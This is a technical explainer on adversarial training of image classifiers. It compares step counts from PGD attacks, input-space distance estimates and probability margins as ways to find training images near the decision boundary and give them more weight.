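# Margins from class probabilities as a measure of distance to the decision boundary, and their use to weight examples in adversarial training

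## Adversarial training and the decision boundary

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Changes to those pixels too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network return the wrong class. Adversarial training is the main defence. An algorithm alters each training image to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach.

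After adversarial training, some images keep their predicted class under every attack that researchers have tried, while others change class after a slight alteration. Since 2021 several groups have tried to exploit this by giving more weight in training to the images that seem easiest to attack, which requires a way to find them with little computation. One candidate is the probability margin, computed directly from the classifier's output as the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class.

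### Logits, softmax and ties

For a problem with K classes, the network computes K raw scores for an input x. These are the logits, z₁(x) to z_K(x). The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability p, which is also the class with the largest logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that practitioners treat the output as a probability distribution, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling the logits gives 0.98, 0.02 and nearly zero. A network with doubled logits would classify every image as before but look more confident.

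The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest probability. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case, with two classes. An input with probability 0.5 for each class lies on the boundary. It lies on the correct side if the true class has probability 0.6 and the other class 0.4, and on the wrong side if those probabilities are swapped. With more classes, the tied probabilities can be lower, such as 0.3 each.

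The decision boundary is a surface in the space of images. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, so the surface sits in 3,072 dimensions and nobody can write it down. Every estimate of a picture's distance to the boundary has to start from the network's output for that picture and the slope of that output.

### Attacks within a bound

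For an image x that the network correctly assigns to class y, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as another valid image x′ that the network assigns to a different class and that lies within a distance ε of x, where ε is the perturbation bound. In effect, x has an adversarial example when the decision boundary passes within ε of it. Most work on CIFAR-10 measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ distance) and sets the bound at 8/255. An attacker may then change all 3,072 pixel values at once, each by up to 8 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

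The standard way to look for one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. The attack needs a loss L, normally the cross-entropy −log p_y, which is large when the true class has low probability. Starting from x plus a little random noise, it repeats one update:

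$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only "up" or "down", so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. The network's parameters θ stay fixed throughout, because the attack changes the image and not the network. (Wang, Liu and colleagues print the gradient with respect to θ in their version of the formula, which is a slip.)

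For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a bound of 8. Seven steps in one direction would add up to 14, so the projection is needed to keep the perturbation within the bound.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the bound, and the evidence that it comes close is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This has held up well for their own model but not for many others.

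### Three training objectives

Ordinary training picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the bound:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step on the resulting images moves the network toward the outer minimum. Danskin's theorem justifies that training step when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but in practice the loss still fell steadily.

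Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on them with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped to 45.8%.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The Mądry network classifies 87.3% of the test images correctly without an attack and 45.8% under attack, so its boundary error is at least 41.5%, even after training meant to push the boundary away.

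Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The first term trains the model to classify the clean image correctly. The second penalises any change in the output within the bound, whether or not the answer was right. The multiplier sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ; the form here follows later papers. As they raised the multiplier from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

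MART, from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, starts from an experiment on which training images matter. They trained a small network adversarially and set aside the 13% of training images that it misclassified even without an attack, along with an equally large set that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network twice, each time leaving one of the two sets unaltered while PGD attacked everything else. Sparing the correctly classified images cost little robustness, whereas sparing the misclassified ones cost a great deal. Their objective accordingly leans on the images that the network handles badly:

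$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)\left(1 - p_y(x)\right)$$

Here x′ is the image that PGD produces. The first two terms are small when the network gives the true class a high probability and the most probable wrong class a low one. The last factor, 1 − p_y(x), falls from near one to near zero as the probability of the true class on the clean image rises. So MART already uses a class probability to weight one term of the loss for each image.

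### Why one model has several robust accuracies

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so each figure is specific to the attack used. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also miss examples that a better search would find. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

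Cross-entropy is a common source of weakness. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When p_y is very close to one, every coefficient in this expression is close to zero, and the whole gradient can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow. Large logits are enough to cause this, and scaling up the logits does not move the decision boundary, as the doubling example showed.

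Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with logits. Their attack, known as CW, works by increasing the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit, which turns positive once the network errs. This difference is the logit margin with its sign reversed. They tried seven objectives, and on handwritten digits, cross-entropy needed changes about a quarter larger on average than the logit difference did.

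Carlini and Wagner's original attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, without a fixed bound. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD on the CW loss inside the usual bound and got 46.8% accuracy, one point above the 45.8% from ordinary PGD. Zhang and colleagues list a CW result of 81.2% for a TRADES model that scored 56.6% under 20-step PGD. The size of that gap suggests that the CW attack was not working well, and results labeled "CW" are hard to interpret without the attack's settings.

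AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced to take such choices out of researchers' hands, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with a rule that halves the step size when progress stalls.
- The same procedure on a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled, aimed at nine rival classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
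- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 models at a bound of 8/255 or 0.031, two nearly equal values. The first two are the Mądry and TRADES models. The other three are defences from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

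| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
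| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |

The choice of attack changes accuracy by a few points for the first two models, but from 89% to zero for the last one. The Atzmon model has a vanishing gradient. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the random search cut accuracy to 20%.

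AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, now relies on it. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, so its figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, though much tighter than the original ones.

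### Gradient masking

The bottom three rows of the table illustrate the problem of gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on it.

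Several signs can reveal gradient masking. A one-step attack may outperform a multi-step one, or an attack without access to the gradients may outperform one with full access. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. Raising the perturbation bound may fail to raise the attack's success rate, though it should if the search is working, because a larger bound only adds options. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure how much of it a network has.

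A change to the training loss can raise a PGD score either by moving the decision boundary away from the data or by making the boundary harder for PGD to find.

### Nearer and farther examples

The min-max objective gives every training image equal weight. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) calls images near the boundary "attackable" and those far from it "guarded", and argues that a network of limited capacity should devote more of it to the attackable ones. This requires ranking tens of thousands of images by their distance to a boundary that has no explicit formula, and ranking them again as training moves it. This raises the questions of whether a quantity that is easy to compute can identify the images nearer the boundary, and whether training should favour them.

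## Estimating the distance in input space

Judging whether a cheap quantity tracks closeness to the boundary requires a standard to compare it with. The natural one is the input-space distance, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the predicted class. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call it the input margin and define it as

$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

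Here ŷ(x) is the class that the network predicts for x, and δ is the change to the input. The infimum is the largest size below which no δ changes the predicted class. The subscript p sets how size is measured. For p = 2, size is Euclidean length, and for p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value, as in the usual bound of 8/255. Comparing the infimum with any bound ε shows whether the image is vulnerable at that bound.

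*DeepFool* (2015), which introduced one of the first gradient-based attacks, already defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the true class instead of the predicted one and require the altered image to be valid, with every pixel value in range. Starting from the true class matters only for images the network misclassifies. Such an image has distance zero under Croce and Hein's definition but a positive distance under that of Ngnawé and colleagues, because small changes can leave a wrong prediction unchanged.

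Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a large network. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function and the distance is easy to find. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and an exact solver has to rule out a nearer boundary in every combination that occurs close to the image. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Exact solvers do work on small networks, up to a practical limit that Ngnawé and colleagues put at about 100,000 activations. Faster methods that give a conservative answer still struggled in 2024 with Wide ResNets, the large networks common in this literature.

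### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the distance can be computed with one division. Suppose a classifier with two inputs has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. If the score at x is 1.4, a change to the inputs reaches the boundary when it lowers the score by 1.4.

In the Euclidean norm, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, parallel to the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so the score falls by 5 for each unit moved along the path, and the distance is 1.4/5 = 0.28. The change to the input is (−0.168, −0.224).

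The maximum norm of a change is the size of the larger shift, so an attacker can shift both inputs by that amount without increasing the norm. The score then falls by 3 + 4 = 7 for each unit that both inputs decrease. The distance to the boundary is 1.4/7 = 0.2, and the change is (−0.2, −0.2).

Both results divide the score by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest fall in score that a change of size one can produce. The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm again, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the rule from Hölder's inequality. If s(x) is the score, w the weights and δ a change that reaches the boundary, then

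$$|s(x)| = |w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_{*}\,\|\delta\|$$

so δ can't be smaller than |s(x)| divided by the dual norm of w.

Multiplying the weights and b by ten turns the score into 14 and the Euclidean dual norm into 50, and the distance is still 0.28. A score therefore has to be divided by a slope to give a distance. Under the maximum norm, the slopes of all the pixel values add up, which also explains why images are so easy to attack. If the 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image averaged 0.1, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, their sum would be about 307. A shift of 0.016 per value, or about 4/255, would then reduce a score of 5 to zero.

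### The first-order estimate

In a network, the score that separates the true class y from a rival class k is the difference between their logits, and its gradient takes the place of the weights. Croce and Hein apply the linear rule to each rival in turn. The smallest result is an estimate of the distance:

$$\hat{d}(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_k(x)\|_{q}}$$

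If only the highest-scoring other class is considered, the estimated distance is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, with q = 1 for the maximum norm and q = 2 for the Euclidean norm. However, another class may have a closer boundary. For example, a class with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 20 has an estimated distance of 0.1, while a class with a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 60 has an estimated distance of only 0.05.

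The formula assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to the boundary. For a ReLU network, this is exactly true only if no unit switches state on the way. Otherwise the first-order estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. For example, if the margin is 1 and falls with a slope of 1 over the first 0.1 of distance and a slope of 10 after that, the estimate is 1 but the true distance is 0.19. If the slope instead starts at 10 and drops to 1 after a distance of 0.05, the estimate is 0.1 but the true distance is 0.55.

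Dividing by the slope to estimate distance is least useful where the function is flat, because a slope close to zero gives a very large distance, whatever the true one is. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss and found that the gradient of the loss tended to vanish at points away from the boundary, with many gradients exactly zero.

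Part of this flatness comes from softmax, and using logits avoids that part. In the two-input example, suppose the logit margin between the two classes is 1.4, so the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. Dividing the difference between the probabilities by the norm of its gradient gives a Euclidean distance of 0.38, but the true distance is 0.28. If the logits are scaled up tenfold, the true distance and the logit formula's estimate are both still 0.28, while the estimate from probabilities rises to more than 12,000.

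### Upper bounds from minimum-norm attacks

Repeating the linear step removes much of its error. DeepFool moves to the estimated boundary, recomputes the slopes there, and continues until the predicted class changes. The end point is an adversarial example, so its distance from the original image is an upper bound on the input-space distance. The bound may be loose, because each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point without keeping the path close to the original image, and DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds.

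Croce and Hein's attack FAB, one of the four in AutoAttack, corrects both weaknesses. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point, and pick the rival class whose estimated boundary is nearest.
2. Find the nearest valid image on that boundary twice, starting once from the current point and once from the original image.
3. Move to a weighted mixture of the two results, overshooting slightly to make sure of crossing. The original image's share depends on the two distances to the boundary and is at most 10% on CIFAR-10.
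4. If the new point has a different class, record it if it is the closest so far. Then go back a tenth of the way toward the original image and carry on.

After the last iteration, FAB interpolates three times along the line between the original image and the best point found. It can then restart from a random point near the original.

Croce and Hein compared attacks on six models for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, at five perturbation bounds each. In the maximum norm, robust accuracy averaged over these 30 cases was 58.8% under DeepFool, 46.1% under PGD with 100 restarts and 45.5% under FAB with 100 restarts. The scale of the logits doesn't affect FAB, because it cancels in the quotient, but it can affect PGD on cross-entropy. On the network from Pang and colleagues, dividing the logits by a million cut accuracy under that PGD attack from 90.2% to 12.9%.

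Even so, FAB's bound can be far too high. In the worst of the 30 cases, FAB left robust accuracy 17 points above the figure from the best attack, and it found no adversarial examples for the Xiao model in the AutoAttack comparison. A minimum-norm attack doesn't show how close its result is to the true minimum distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that different attacks, and even different settings of one attack, can return different distances for the same image. The usual remedy is to run several attacks and take the smallest distance found. *AttackBench* (2024) does this with a limit of 2,000 queries per attack, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. This gives a tighter upper bound, but its remaining error is still unknown.

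Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB alone to estimate distances for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on a range of robust models. To check these estimates, they compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that bound. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models. This agreement supports the estimated number of images on each side of 8/255, but it is weaker evidence about the distance of any particular image, because individual distances can be wrong without changing the share.

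### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound guarantees that no attack can succeed within a certain distance, and it requires a limit on how fast the logit margin can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If L is such a constant for the logit margin, the margin can't reach zero before the input has moved by the margin divided by L:

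$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x) \ge \frac{z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)}{L}$$

In the linear example, L is 5 in the Euclidean norm and the bound is 0.28, the exact distance.

Many methods instead limit the change in each logit separately. The true class's logit can then fall while a rival's rises, so the gap between them can close twice as fast as either logit changes. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that if no class score moves by more than a given amount, the margin falls by at most twice that amount. The denominator therefore becomes 2L. Ngnawé and colleagues write the relation without the 2, which is correct if L limits the change in the margin itself.

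This bound has the same numerator as the first-order estimate when the nearest rival is the highest-scoring one. The estimate divides by the slope at x, whereas the bound divides by L, which has to cover the steepest slope anywhere. This is because the smallest valid L for a smooth function equals its largest gradient norm, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. One steep spot far from every image therefore lowers the bound for all of them. A constant that covers only the neighbourhood of x gives a better bound but has to be computed separately for each image.

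Finding the smallest valid L for a deep network is also NP-hard. Finding L for each layer and multiplying the results takes less computation, and it gives a valid L because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. However, the product is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but the pair returns its input unchanged and has a true constant of 1. Ten such pairs would give a product above one million.

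Another option is to sample the gradient at many points, but the samples can miss the steepest point, so the quotient is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Dividing every logit margin by a single network-wide constant L does not change how the images are ranked.

### What the estimates cost

| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | The distance itself | Exponential in network size in the worst case |
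| First-order estimate | An approximation that can err either way | One forward pass and, on CIFAR-10, up to nine backward passes per image |
| FAB | An upper bound | Two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, for every restart |
| Logit margin divided by L | A lower bound | One computation of L per network, then one forward pass per image |

With 100 iterations and 10 restarts, FAB would need about 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image. Croce and Hein report 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10 restarts. At that speed, measuring all 50,000 training images once would take almost 17 hours. Faster hardware would shorten this, but the distances soon go out of date because training moves the boundary. FAB's computation also grows with the number of classes, because step 1 needs a gradient for each. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein offer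 a version that targets one chosen rival class at a time.

FAB is thus affordable for checking a finished model, and much too slow for reweighting every image throughout training.

### Counting attack steps

Adversarial training already runs PGD on every image, and the number of steps that PGD needs is available almost for free. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* builds its method, GAIRAT, on this step count, and gives more weight to images with low counts. For a clean image x with true class y, a step size α and a maximum of T steps, the algorithm is:

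1. Set the working image to x and the count κ to zero.
2. If the network assigns the working image to y, add one to κ.
3. Take one PGD step of size α, including the projection.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until PGD has taken T steps. Return the working image for training, and κ as the estimate.

An image that the network misclassifies from the start has a count of 0, unless the attack accidentally corrects the mistake. If the first step changes the class, the count is 1. The forward pass that PGD uses to compute its gradient also gives the prediction in line 2, so counting adds almost no computation.

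The count κ can differ from the least number of steps needed to cross the boundary for two reasons. First, the loop continues after the first success, because training calls for a high-loss image, so κ rises again if a later step carries the working image back to the correct side. Second, the algorithm checks the image (line 2) before taking each step (line 3), so it never checks the final image. With T = 10, an image that first crosses the boundary on the tenth step has a count of 10, and so does an image that stays on the correct side through all ten steps.

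The paper converts the count into a distance by multiplying it by α. Its ResNet-18 experiments use 10 steps of 0.007 and a perturbation limit of 0.031. For low counts, the product is an upper bound on the distance. Three steps from the clean image can't change any pixel value by more than 0.021, so if the third step crosses the boundary, the distance is at most 0.021. Five steps could cover 0.035, but the projection limits the change in each pixel value to 0.031. Counts from 5 to 9 therefore all put the distance at 0.031 or less, and the differences among them reflect how quickly PGD raised the loss.

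The experiments also add random noise of up to ε per pixel value to the image before the first PGD step, which the printed algorithm leaves out. The attack may therefore start nearly ε away from the clean image, so even a count of 1 guarantees only that the distance to the boundary is at most ε. Because the noise is random, the same image can also get different counts from the same network.

As evidence that low counts mark images near the boundary, the paper plots 1,000 training images from each class, coloured by count, with the network's ten logits reduced to two dimensions. Images with low counts mostly lie between the classes. This supports a link between the count and the logits, but the plots do not measure distance in input space.

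Wang and colleagues object that the count depends on the path of the attack. They followed one image through 50 steps of PGD. The loss had almost stopped rising by step 14 and the network's answer was still correct at the end, so the image got a count of 50, the value of a very safe image. They then attacked the same image with a better optimiser, which added momentum (carrying over part of the previous movement) and searched at each step for the step size that raised the loss most. This attack succeeded at step 15 according to the text, or step 14 according to the figure caption. The example proves that the count can be badly wrong, but a single image can't show how often this happens.

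Wang and colleagues acknowledge that counting the better optimiser's steps would not solve the problem. The optimiser still follows gradients and can get stuck, and its steps vary in length, so their number no longer corresponds to a distance. FAB can get stuck too, but it measures the distance between the original image and the adversarial example, so the result does not depend on the route between them, whereas two PGD runs can reach the same example with different step counts.

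Their other objection is that the count takes very few values. With a maximum of 10, there are only eleven for 50,000 training images. In their histogram for CIFAR-10, most images with a count of 10 were safe, but a small share were vulnerable, and GAIRAT would give these the lowest weight. Wang and colleagues blame this for GAIRAT's weakness against attacks other than PGD. GAIRAT's own records of ordinary adversarial training also show that the number of images surviving all ten steps grows during training, with a jump when the learning rate first drops.

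Smaller steps would give the count a finer scale but require more computation. With α = 0.001, PGD needs 31 steps to reach the bound of 0.031, about three times as many as the ten-step attack. PGD would still not search beyond the bound, so an image whose distance to the decision boundary is slightly more than the bound would have the same count as one many times farther away.

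## Computing a margin from class probabilities

Instead of counting attack steps, Wang and colleagues compare two of the probabilities that the network returns for a single image. For an image x with true class y, the probability margin (PM) is

$$\mathrm{PM}(x, y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

Computing the margin takes one forward pass and a search for the most probable wrong class. It also requires the true label, which is available for training images but not for new ones. To spot vulnerable predictions in deployed models, Ngnawé and colleagues therefore use the predicted class instead of the true one, so their margin is never negative.

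### Sign and size

PM lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the network is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the true class ties for the highest probability. If the probabilities of four classes are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, PM is 0.20 when the first class is the true one, −0.20 when the second is, and −0.45 when the fourth is.

PM depends on the probabilities of the other classes as well as that of the true class. In a ten-class problem where the true class has probability 0.5, PM is zero if one other class has the remaining 0.5, and 0.44 if the remainder is split equally among the other nine. The factor 1 − p_y in MART is 0.5 in both cases.

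Wang and colleagues sort images into a safe area with large positive PMs, an area around the boundary with small positive PMs, and a wrong-prediction area with negative PMs. They regard the wrong-prediction area as the most critical, so a lower PM always means a more vulnerable image. For misclassified images, this ranking differs from a ranking by closeness to the boundary. An image with a PM of −0.9 ranks as more vulnerable than one with a PM of −0.05, although the second is much closer to a tie. Both have distance zero under the definition of input-space distance that starts from the true class. PM can therefore estimate distance only for images that the network classifies correctly.

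### Origins in learning theory

The formula comes from work on generalisation, or how well a classifier's results on its training data predict its results on new data. In *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002) defined the margin m of a labelled example as the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class, and counted a margin of zero or less as an error. The scores can be any real numbers. Applying the definition to a network's logits gives the logit margin. Wang and colleagues applied it to softmax probabilities instead.

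Koltchinskii and Panchenko used the margin to bound the error rate on new data. With K classes and n training examples, their bound has the form

$$P(m \le 0) \;\le\; P_n(m \le \delta) + \frac{8K(2K-1)}{\delta}\,R_n + \text{smaller terms}$$

The left side is the error rate on new data. The first term on the right is the share of training examples with a margin of at most δ, for any 0 < δ ≤ 1. R_n measures how well the available score functions can fit random signs, so it grows with the flexibility of the classifier. With high probability, the bound holds for all available classifiers at once.

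A classifier with large margins on its training data thus has a better guarantee on new data. The theorem applies only to unaltered examples, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker. It also corrects for scale. Doubling every score doubles both the margins and R_n, so larger scores alone do not improve the main terms. PM has no such correction when it is used in place of a distance.

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, had already used the same difference of probabilities in adversarial training. They called it the "confidence margin" and credited it to a 2019 paper by Zhang and Liang. They computed it on the attacked image, where a positive margin means that the attack failed. They were concerned about an attacker who concentrates on the most vulnerable images instead of attacking all images equally, and they pointed out that an attacker with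 full access to the model can also compute the margin and use it to choose targets.

### Clean image, attacked image, or both

Wang and colleagues define three versions of PM. Here x′ is the image that PGD returns after its last step, t is the step count, and x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image that PGD has reached after t steps:

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}} = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}} = p_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x')$$

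$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}} = p_y(x) - p_y(x^{(t)})$$

These are the margin on the clean image (clean PM), the margin on the attacked image (attacked PM), and the drop in the true class's probability from the clean image to the image at the step count (the probability drop).

| Version | Added computation in adversarial training | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean PM | One forward pass, or none with TRADES or MART | Images nearer a tie are easier to attack |
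| Attacked PM | None | PGD ends near the worst image within the bound |
| Probability drop | One forward pass, or none with TRADES or MART | PGD crosses the boundary, and the probability lost on the way reflects the distance |

The attacked PM takes no added computation because the training loss already requires the probabilities for x′. TRADES and MART also use the probabilities for the clean image, so the clean PM takes no extra pass with either method. In plain adversarial training it adds one forward pass, which is little computation compared with ten steps of PGD, each with a forward and a backward pass. All three versions take little enough computation to be recomputed whenever an image comes up in training, unlike distances from FAB.

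Margins computed on clean images and on attacked images can rank the images differently. In a simplified example, a network has two classes and its logit margin falls at a constant slope as an image changes, so the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the slope. The perturbation bound is 0.031, and the attack is perfect.

| Image | Logit margin | Slope | Distance | Clean PM | Attacked PM |
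|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 120 | 0.025 | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| C | 10 | 200 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Only A is close enough to the boundary for an attack within the bound to cross it. The clean PM is still much higher for A than for B, because it does not reflect the slope. The attacked PM ranks A below B, because a steeper slope lets the attack remove more of the margin, and its sign separates A from B and C. Its size is still a poor measure of distance, since B and C are equally far from the boundary but have attacked PMs of 0.19 and 0.96.

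In real networks too, if the network classifies the clean image correctly, a negative attacked PM proves that the image is vulnerable, but a positive one doesn't prove that it is either vulnerable or robust.

The probability drop has a more basic problem, which is that a small value can also be a sign of robustness. Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of vulnerability, as with the other two versions. This makes sense when the attack succeeds. With two classes, the true class's probability is 0.5 at the boundary, so an image that starts at 0.95 loses about 0.45 on the way there, and one that starts at 0.6 loses about 0.1. The drop is then half of the clean PM and gives no additional information. When the attack fails, however, the formula uses the image after the last step, and a small drop means that ten steps of PGD hardly affected the network's output. An image whose true-class probability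 falls only from 0.99 to 0.97 would count as extremely vulnerable, although it resisted the attack almost completely.

Wang and colleagues left the probability drop out of their experiments because its range is 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, and because they considered it very close in meaning to the clean PM. They compared the clean and attacked PM by training CIFAR-10 networks with weights based on each. Switching from the clean to the attacked PM changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.25% to 44.10% for plain adversarial training, from 46.70% to 47.20% for MART, and from 49.52% to 50.60% for TRADES. They concluded that the attacked PM is slightly better and used it from then on. The difference for plain adversarial training is smaller than the spread between runs, so the evidence for the attacked PM comes from the other two objectives, mainly TRADES.

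### Dependence on the attack

Wang and colleagues describe all three versions as "path-independent", unlike the step count. They call a measure path-dependent if it can change while the attack's start and end points stay the same.

The clean PM clearly passes this test, as it involves no attack. The same image and the same network always give the same value.

The attacked PM also doesn't depend on the path PGD took, but only because its definition holds the end point x′ fixed. In practice the attack produces x′, and a different attack or random start can end somewhere else. This happened with the image that Wang and colleagues used as evidence against the step count. Its attacked PM was positive under ordinary PGD, which failed, and negative under the improved optimiser, which succeeded. In their conclusion they describe PM as free of "any involvement of the PGD iterations", but this is true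 only of the clean PM.

The attacked PM has an advantage over the step count when PGD stops just short of the boundary. The attacked PM is then slightly above zero, so the image still looks vulnerable, whereas its step count is the maximum, the same as for the safest images.

The probability drop doesn't meet even the narrow definition. Two PGD runs can finish at the same image after one crossed the boundary at its third step and the other at its sixth. The formula then uses a different x⁽ᵗ⁾ for each run, and the true class can have different probabilities at those two points. The drop also isn't continuous in the way that Wang and colleagues intend. It can take any value in its range, but if a slight change in the network delays the crossing by one step, the drop jumps to the value computed from the next image.

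### Probabilities compared with logits

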